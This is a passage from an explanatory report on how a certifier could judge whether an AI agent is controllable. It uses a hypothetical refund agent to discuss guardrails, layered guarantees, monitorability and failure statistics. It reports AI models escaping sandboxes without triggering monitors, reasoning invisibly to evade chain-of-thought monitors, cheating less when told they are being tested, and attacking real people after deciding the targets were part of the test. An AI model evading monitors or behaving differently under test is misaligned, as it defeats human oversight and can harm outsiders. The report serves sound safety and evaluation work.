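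Hong and colleagues then analysed the rules for three agents in detail: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. The medical tests had no suitable rules, so the researchers used AI models to generate some, partly through a hazard analysis. They looked for rules that any of six kinds of guardrail could enforce:

- checking the details of a tool call, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it
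- rejecting output in the wrong format
- requiring one step before another, such as a login before any other action
- tracking where information goes
- asking the user for confirmation through fixed code
- replacing the agent's own wording with a fixed message

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74%: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93. The other five, all medical, required the software to track information or the order of steps.

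The 74% figure may not carry over to a typical company. It comes from three rulebooks, one written by AI, and the researchers had already set aside tests whose rules were too vague to check. It also weights every rule equally, so a rule about greeting customers counts as much as one about dosage. The enforceable rules could therefore cover much more or much less than 74% of the danger.

The rules that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, forbade invented information, required a conversation to follow a set procedure, or depended on common sense. A certifier can expect similar gaps in enforcing the refund agent's rules, especially those for its emails.

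### Safety and usefulness with exact rules

Companies may worry that strict checks will make an agent less useful. Hong and colleagues tested this by running the three agents with and without symbolic guardrails. Each agent's instructions contained the full rules in both conditions.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
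|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every case. This was guaranteed, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the guardrails enforced. In a separate set of 50 medical tasks, a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. Without guardrails, the agent broke one in 62% of the tasks.

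The more informative result is that the agents became more useful: task completion rose in all four comparisons, although the two airline increases could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can try a permitted alternative, whereas an unblocked agent completes the wrong action and stops. Both models are old by late 2026, and a newer one might break fewer rules without help, but there would still be no guarantee that it would follow them.

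The guarantee also depends on where the guardrail gets its information. For some tools, the researchers required the agent to supply an extra detail, such as the customer's identity, for the guardrail to compare with the ticket. If the agent supplies the wrong identity, the result may be wrong even though the guardrail makes the comparison correctly. The retailer should take the customer's identity from the login record instead.

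### One exact rule and one that needs judgement

The retailer can exactly enforce the rule that an order's refunds must never exceed what the customer paid for it. Before each payment, the software checks that

new refund ≤ amount paid − earlier refunds

using figures from the order database. If a customer paid £80 and has already received £30, the software allows up to £50, whatever the agent has read or concluded.

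Even this rule can fail if two copies of the agent handle complaints about the same order at the same time. Each may read that the customer has received nothing, and each may then pay £80. To prevent this, the software has to check the balance and reserve the money in one atomic step, so that the second check includes the first payment. A certifier should test simultaneous requests as well as ordinary ones.

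Suppose the retailer also tells the agent to offer a goodwill payment only if the customer asks for one. A customer writes, "I hope you'll do something about this." Code can't determine whether that is a request. Hong and colleagues found a nearly identical rule in the airline's policy, and noted that a designer could make it exact by blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation".

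The retailer could similarly add a "request compensation" button to its complaint form and block goodwill payments unless the customer has pressed it. Software can enforce this rule, but it differs from the original because customers who ask in their own words get nothing until someone directs them to the button. The retailer could instead keep the original rule and have a second AI model judge each message, but the model would get some of them wrong. The certifier should know which version the retailer chose, because only the button supports a claim that a forbidden payment can't happen.

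### A chain of probable guarantees

If some checks can't be exact, a certifier needs a way to combine guarantees that hold only most of the time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks, each with a contract that states what the layer assumes, what it guarantees if the assumption holds, and with what probability. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

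Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents before 15:00, bring water if needed, and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting. The first layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's rules, before the robot has observed anything. The second uses sensor data to check whether conditions are within the operational design domain, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third uses tools such as control barrier functions while the robot moves, and limits the force of its arm as it hands over a glass.

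Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer could do all this, because the information needed arrives at different times. For example, nobody can tell from the plan alone that a resident will step into the corridor. Their argument is convincing for a robot. For the refund agent, the third layer would mostly consist of the payment software's limits, which can provide certainty rather than a probability.

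If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then whatever the connection between their failures,

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With 0.99 for each layer, the result is at least 0.97. If this bound applied to each complaint and the refund agent handled 300 a day, about nine a day could go wrong. If one layer managed only 0.90, the bound would fall to 0.88, and perfecting the other two would raise it only to 0.90.

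A second formula, meant to improve on this bound, is wrong as printed. It adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, which makes the total an upper bound, not another lower bound as claimed. Suppose one flaw makes all three layers fail together in 10% of tasks, and they never fail otherwise. The formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 1, so a certifier who relied on it would conclude that the system was certain to be safe. The simpler bound gives 0.7, which is pessimistic but valid. Such shared failures are realistic, since Bensalem and colleagues warn that layers built on the same language model may fail together.

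The proposal is an argument without experiments, and one of its open problems is how to handle changing conditions. For example, a certifier might estimate the probabilities during ordinary weeks, and then a product recall might bring many unfamiliar complaints. A traditional contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues want "robust" contracts, in which a small departure from the assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportionate amount.

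That requires a way to measure the departure, and nobody yet has one for differences in meaning, such as a forged notice. Even when its surroundings stay the same, the agent can change by producing a kind of plan that the testers never saw. The retailer also has to estimate the probabilities again from new records if it replaces the model. Those estimates are difficult even under stable conditions, because an agent's steps depend on earlier ones and the usual statistical formulas assume independent trials.

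### Whether the monitor can see what matters

The payment software needs only the details of the payment, but a monitor that looks for deception or a misunderstood policy needs information about why the agent is acting. This is an informal version of the earlier observability problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the term monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

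The most useful evidence so far has been the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Developers commonly have one AI model read another's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors limited to actions and final outputs do far worse than those that read the reasoning, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. If the refund agent wrote that a notice from head office looked odd but that it would pay anyway, a monitor could catch the problem before the payment.

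But a model doesn't have to write its reasoning down. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model in the test solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

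Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* earlier put the figure at about three minutes and projected 25 minutes by 2030. The two studies used different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the ability has clearly grown quickly. Redwood Research thought three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for a complex long-term plan. Most refund decisions would take a person less than three minutes, so a certifier can't assume that the refund agent's written reasoning contains the reason for a payment.

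AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test measured whether models can do this when instructed, not how often they do it unprompted.

Another AISI test examined monitors that check only an agent's actions. Researchers told models to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers used a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. This favours combining the monitor with firm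 limits, because an agent has to do more to leave a stronger sandbox, which gives the monitor more actions to detect.

### Why reasoning is becoming less visible

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) traces the trend to ordinary improvements in how developers build models. The study measured how well models reason without writing and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that had learned to predict text better in their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's internal design improved it too. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

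Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. A retailer that upgrades to a better model may therefore lose some of its ability to see what the agent is doing, so a certifier's approval should lapse when the model changes if it relies on readable reasoning.

Training can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model's reasoning to retain as much information as possible about its eventual output. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor. In unaltered models, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three sets of tests. The decline may therefore depend partly on what developers choose to train for,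 although a customer such as the retailer can't make that choice.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A monitor could skip the written reasoning and inspect the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it works. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate these numbers into text. They train two copies of the model together: one describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have captured much of the information in them.

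Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other techniques supported those findings. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and be wrong. A certifier would need to know how often that happens on the agent's actual work.

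In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved towards such tools partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Until that work is finished, a certifier has little basis for accepting such a monitor as the main safeguard. The retailer probably couldn't use one independently anyway, because reading activations requires access to the model's internals and most companies can use a leading model only through its developer's service.

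### Using a monitor that makes mistakes

A monitor that is itself a language model doesn't fit the original design of run-time assurance, which requires the monitor to be simple and verified. It can still be useful if the retailer measures its errors and chooses a fallback that accounts for them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside an AI company to test whether its monitors cover every place where agents work, would detect a rogue agent, and can themselves be trusted.

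Suppose the refund agent handles 300 complaints a day, three of which contain a forged notice. A monitor that flags 90% of the forgeries and 2% of the honest complaints would raise about nine alarms a day, six of them false. If each alarm shut down the whole agent, staff would have to restart it about nine times a day and might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. They could easily review the flagged complaints themselves if each alarm held up only the complaint that triggered it.

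The monitor would miss about two forgeries a week. With the £200 limit on each refund, these would cost the retailer at most about £420 a week. But that estimate assumes the misses are independent of each other, and forgeries with similar wording might all get through. The monitor's 90% success rate would then offer little protection, and the retailer's loss would depend on the daily cap.

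## How much testing a claim of control needs

The estimate that the monitor would miss about two forged notices a week assumes that it catches 90% of them. A tester could support the 90% figure by planting 29 forgeries and seeing the monitor catch every one. Claims about rarer failures need many more trials, sometimes more than anyone can run.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The zero-failure formula used for driver trials works for any test with two outcomes. To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails in no more than one task in N, a tester needs roughly 3N trials without a failure. GenCtrl's sample sizes also grow this way as an outcome gets rarer.

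| Claimed failure rate, at most | Clean trials needed | Time at 300 complaints a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 27 years |

As in the driver trials, a system has to be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. To have an 80% chance of completing 3 million tasks without a failure, an agent could fail no more than about once in 13 million tasks.

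Whether one failure in a million is acceptable depends on how many tasks the system handles. The retailer could reasonably accept that rate for its refund agent, which would fail about once every nine years. The model's developer should not accept it if the model handles ten million tasks a day for all its customers, because that would mean about ten failures a day.

A failure rate also means little unless the reader knows which tasks it covers. The four break-ins reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) amount to one in every 120 million records searched. But most of those records showed no sign that the model could reach the internet. Among the 9.2 million that Anthropic flagged for such signs, the rate was one in 2.3 million. In Anthropic's first search, which covered only cybersecurity runs where it thought internet access was possible,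 the rate was one in 47,000.

The rate can be higher still when the model has a real opportunity. AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't measure one underlying rate, but they show why a certifier should ask how often a failure occurred in the runs where it was possible.

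### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA analysed this problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for software that could crash an airliner is no more than one failure in a billion hours. Supporting a claim to meet this target takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years, by the zero-failure formula. The test would last 342 years even with 1,000 copies running at once.

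In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a run of successes should lead an observer to believe. In a simple version of their argument, the observer's earlier evidence is worth b successful trials. After n real successes, the probability that the next m trials will also succeed is

(b + n) / (b + n + m)

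If the observer has almost no earlier evidence, b is close to zero, and after 3,000 successes the chance of another 3,000 without a failure is only about 50%. To be 95% sure of a million more successes, the observer needs b + n to be 19 million. If n is only 3,000, nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Showing that their death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years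 for the same fleet, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart.

All three papers are about what testing can establish, so they don't imply that very reliable systems are impossible. Airliners fly safely even though nobody measured beforehand whether their software would fail as rarely as once in a billion hours.

### What can add to the tests

One reply is that certifiers usually start with some evidence. They may know that engineers proved part of the software correct, or that a similar system has worked for years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly argues from experience with the company's earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. It also acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, the earlier models' record would count as few trials, and there is no agreed way to choose b for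 a new model.

Another reply is to use two different systems, so that both must fail before harm occurs. If each failed once in 1,000 tasks and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million. But the assumption of independence is weak. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program separately, then ran each on a million test cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), they reported that versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli added that confirming independence at very low failure rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

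Littlewood and John Rushby found a partial way round this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They paired a complex system with one simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. The probability that both fail on a task is then at most

(probability that the complex system fails) × (probability that the simple one contains any fault)

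Suppose the refund agent tries to exceed the £200 limit in 1 in 1,000 tasks, and careful analysis leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that the payment software's check has any fault. The chance of an excessive payment is then at most one in a million per task. The retailer can test the first figure in ten days and support the second by examining a few lines of code. This calculation doesn't apply to a second language model, such as a monitor, because it is too complex for anyone to argue that it contains no faults.

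Testers can also present dangerous situations more often than they arise naturally, then correct for the difference. Suppose one complaint in 10,000 contains a forged notice. If the agent handles 299 forgeries correctly, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than 1% of them. That limits failures from forged notices to one complaint in a million, which would take about 3 million trials to show using ordinary complaints. Feng, Sun and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), training simulated drivers to create dangerous encounters. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

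The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous and how common they are. If forgeries became ten times as common, the limit in the example would rise to one complaint in 100,000. The 299 trials would also miss a failure unrelated to forgeries. People who build simulations may also leave out the real-world feature that causes a failure.

### What the formula assumes

The zero-failure formula requires independent trials. If a tester runs 100 complaints 30 times each, and the agent always treats the same complaint in the same way, the 3,000 runs contain only 100 independent results. They support a success rate of 97%, not 99.9%. Different complaints with similar wording cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice.

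Correlation between failures matters after deployment too. An average of ten failures a day might mean ten unrelated mistakes every day, or no mistakes for 99 days and 1,000 on the next. The second pattern is plausible for AI agents because many copies share one model, and the same input can mislead all of them. If the retailer runs ten copies of the refund agent, each with its own £20,000 daily cap, a forgery that fools every copy could cost £200,000 in a day. The copies need a shared cap as well as individual ones.

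The trials must also resemble the inputs the system will meet, and some of those may come from fraudsters, who don't choose complaints at random. An agent that fails on one ordinary complaint in a million may fail every time for someone who has found the right wording. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is an improvement, but once someone has found such a method, others can reuse it in seconds. A certifier should therefore ask how much skill and time an attack took, as well as how often random trials failed.

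The system also has to stay the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced new versions ten weeks after 5.1, and the refund agent handles 21,000 complaints in that time. If the retailer changed models that often and restarted the count each time, even a perfect record could never support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 7,000. The retailer could keep the old version for as long as the developer offered it. Combining trials from several versions would give a lower figure, but only by assuming that the new version is no worse.

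New tools have the same effect. If the retailer lets the agent start issuing gift codes after 3,000 clean trials, those trials provide no evidence about how it will issue them. The new tool may also change how the agent uses its old ones, so testing only the new tool would not be enough.

Finally, the formula holds only if testers notice every failure. When AISI used an automatic monitor to look for models cheating on its tests, it treated the counts as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. If a monitor finds only half the failures, 2,995 trials with no detected failures support a limit of one failure in 500 instead of one in 1,000.

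### When the system recognises the test

More trials cannot correct for a system that behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with what regulators call a defeat device, software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The cars met the American limit on nitrogen oxides during the test but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation.

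A laboratory could have repeated that test three million times without a failure. West Virginia University researchers found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable equipment on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory.

AI models can also recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A highly aware model can still be invariant, and its test results then remain useful. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to say that it suspects a test but asks it to behave consistently anyway.

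The comparison with Volkswagen therefore holds only if a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Even then, Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device on purpose, and investigators could look for its triggers in the code. A model may learn in training to distinguish tests from real work without anyone intending it, and the signs it uses may be subtle and vary between versions.

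*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) comes closest to showing a similar effect. It used a honeypot, a test that gives a model an easy opportunity to misbehave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added one line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

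These results are tentative and come from a few days' work. Because the tests were expensive, peralice tested only one change to the prompt, the most telling one from an earlier study, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it work out that it is being tested. Still, across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it also exploited flaws in a programming task that was not a honeypot. A certifier who saw only the honeypot results might have thought the cheating problem was nearly solved.

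### Reading the published figures

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. That doesn't mean the model concluded that it was, or that it changed its behavior. The figure also doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real work, because that depends on how often it considers the same question during real work.

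Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it also suspected a test in 90% of real tasks, most of its good behaviour would continue after deployment, but if it did so in only 1%, the test results would be almost worthless. A certifier needs to measure how often the model suspects a test, both during testing and in deployment, and how that suspicion affects its behaviour.

Anthropic's own audits used a narrower measure. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each record from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the readings linked that awareness to a specific choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema. These figures are stronger evidence of an effect than the 96%, but cheema objects that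 Anthropic said little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

*Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of audit records, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures aren't directly comparable, because privately considering whether it's a test, letting that possibility shape a choice, and considering it in a different institute's test are different events.

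The sandbox results look more reassuring. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often models used files or credentials from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The difference between the two newer models is too small to matter, but chance is unlikely to explain how much better both did than Mythos 5.

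Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better in reruns of the AISI incident because of better training or because they are better at recognising tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios. In the worst case, it never escaped when it suspected a test, so it would have escaped in about 78% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing. If its suspicion had no effect, that rate would be 3.1%. The 96% comes from a different test, so the 78% illustrates the uncertainty and is not an estimate.

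The percentages also don't predict how often a model would escape in ordinary use, where it may have less reason or opportunity. But even 3.1% is too high if only the sandbox keeps an agent from customers' bank details, so the retailer would need a stronger barrier whichever explanation is right.

### More realistic tests and better access

The most direct response is to make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. The retailer could send its agent genuine complaints as they arrive, while software records each payment the agent proposes and returns a normal confirmation without paying anything. Staff would handle the same complaints separately. The agent would receive the same first messages as in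 real work, but it might infer that it was being tested if customers' replies didn't match what it had told them.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in its cybersecurity tests because real attackers would have it, and some agents used it against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each run and a review of how the institute designs its tests. These changes protect outsiders, but a restricted connection may also show the agent that it is being tested.

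Evaluators can measure how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. They can run the same task with and without a statement that it is a test, as peralice did, or use tools that read the model's internal activity to compare runs in which it seems suspicious with runs in which it doesn't. A large difference would show that the ordinary test result can't be trusted. A small difference would be less conclusive, because the model might have been suspicious in both sets of runs. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

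Records of real work avoid some of these problems. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI gives its models fixed tests, but also monitors them during training and internal use and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Outside evaluators can use such records only if the developer shares them. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could carry out AI research, it had access through the developer's interface and some information from Anthropic. For a broader picture of how AI research is being automated, METR refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. That work concerned ability rather than control, but an evaluator of control who can only send prompts faces the same limit and can't check whether a model behaves differently in its daily work.

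### What one failure proves

One confirmed failure is enough to disprove a claim that an agent never does something. If the claim is about a rate, how much one failure counts against it depends on how many trials the tester ran. If an agent failed at most once in a million tasks, the chance of a failure in the first 1,000 would be no more than about 0.1%, so one failure there would be strong evidence against the claim, but a single failure in 3 million trials would be unsurprising.

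A failure is well founded if it really happened, the deployment caused it, and it occurred in conditions that the claim covers. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. A developer could dismiss this failure on the grounds that no real user would set an impossible task only if the operating envelope excluded such tasks. The refund agent may well face impossible tasks, such as complaints that it has no permitted way to resolve.

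Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating failures as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which developers might otherwise take as a reason to dismiss them. In simulated copies of the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 often argued, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour.

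Volkswagen's cars behaved better when they detected a test, whereas Mythos 5 justified behaving worse by deciding that its surroundings weren't real. The model made that mistake about real people during AISI's exercise, so it could make it again in deployment. Bad behaviour therefore still counts against a model that suspects it is being tested, although good behaviour under the same suspicion is only weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

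AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 interviews, found that experts disagree about whether misbehaviour in artificial situations such as honeypots is meaningful. This disagreement matters less when a failure affects real systems. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

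Passing a trial does not prove a claim of control, because the strength of the evidence always depends on assumptions about independence, inputs, changes and the model's awareness of the test. It also depends on how many times the developer tried. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing a trial that requires 2,995 tasks with no failures. If a retailer made a small, useless adjustment after each failed trial and tried again, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The certifier should therefore ask for the results of every attempt, including those the retailer abandoned.

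## Rules that already require a judgement before use

A certifier can insist on seeing every test result only if some rule gives it the power to refuse certification. The oldest rule of this kind is in the law of war, which requires governments to judge a new weapon before using it and bans weapons whose effects nobody can limit. Rules for AI are newer, and several require only a plan or a report from developers.

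### Weapons whose effects nobody can limit

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Article 51(4) describes three kinds: attacks not aimed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, and attacks with a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Firing a rocket too inaccurate to aim at a barracks is an example of the second kind. In the terms used for AI agents, the rocket isn't steerable. An attack with a germ is an example of the third kind. The germ can be released precisely over the barracks, but it isn't bounded, because nobody can keep it from spreading to the town.

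An international court has applied this test to a real weapon. In 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing at least seven people. Each rocket could scatter 288 bomblets. At its maximum range of 50 kilometres, it could miss by about a kilometre in any direction, so it could land anywhere within about 3 square kilometres of the city. In *Prosecutor v. Martić* (2007), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the rocket could not hit specific targets, because of its characteristics and the range from which it was fired. The tribunal was judging a particular deployment, and the same rocket might have passed the test if fired from much closer at troops in open country.

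The tribunal ruled 12 years after the attack. Article 36 of the Protocol is meant to produce a legal judgement earlier. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published a guide to these reviews in 2006. Reviewers first check whether a treaty or an established rule bans the weapon outright, as a treaty does for biological weapons. If not, they apply the general rules, including those on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate attacks. If no existing rule covers the weapon, they consider the principles of humanity and the public conscience. Among other things, they examine the weapon's accuracy, its failure rate, the area it affects, and whether its effects can be controlled in time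 and space. They judge the weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every possible misuse.

A review can permit a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on firing it into towns, because the weapon may be unlawful in only some circumstances. Those conditions form an operating envelope. A retailer could review its refund agent in the same way and decide that it may run only while an overseer is on duty. But the retailer would be unwise to copy the rule about misuse, since fraudsters will look for uses that the retailer didn't expect.

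A review depends on predicting what the weapon will do. Engineers can fire several hundred shells and measure how they spread, but a weapon that picks its own targets will strike different places depending on what it encounters. In 2021, the ICRC therefore recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended a ban on those that target people. For the rest, it recommended limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use, and a requirement that human supervisors be able to intervene in time.

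Under the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, an opponent would only have to show that nobody could say what a weapon would do, not that it would hit civilians. Of the positions described here, this comes closest to a verdict of "uncontrollable" before use. However, the ICRC's wording leaves the word "sufficiently" open to interpretation. Armies accept artillery even though crews can predict only the pattern of where shells will land, not where each one will. It is unclear how much of a pattern would be enough for a weapon whose errors depend on what its sensors detect. The United States and some other military powers have also argued that existing law covers such weapons.

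### Approval under Directive 3000.09

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a legal review of new weapons. For most autonomous weapons, it also requires senior officials to make a judgement about control. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them.

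At the first approval, the officials examine the design. It must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate the weapon, and it must take account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The weapon must also keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request more input from the operator.

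Before the second approval, testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching its functions off, and someone has to monitor its surroundings, data and use for changes that could cause failures.

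Limits on time and area can contain a weapon even if nobody can recall it. Suppose a munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes. Without restrictions, it could strike anywhere within 50 kilometres of its launch point, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. If its software confines it to a square 5 kilometres across and disarms it after ten minutes, the commander has only 25 square kilometres to check for civilians. But the confinement depends on the munition's navigation, so the testers would have to try jamming it.

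The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Smaller software changes also need testing. The directive assumes that engineers can describe the weapon by its "operating states" and a matrix of the possible moves between them, so that they can test each new state. This method would suit the software around the refund agent, which might have states such as "working" and "stopped". Nobody can write such a matrix for the agent's language model, because the model's next action depends on whatever text is in its context.

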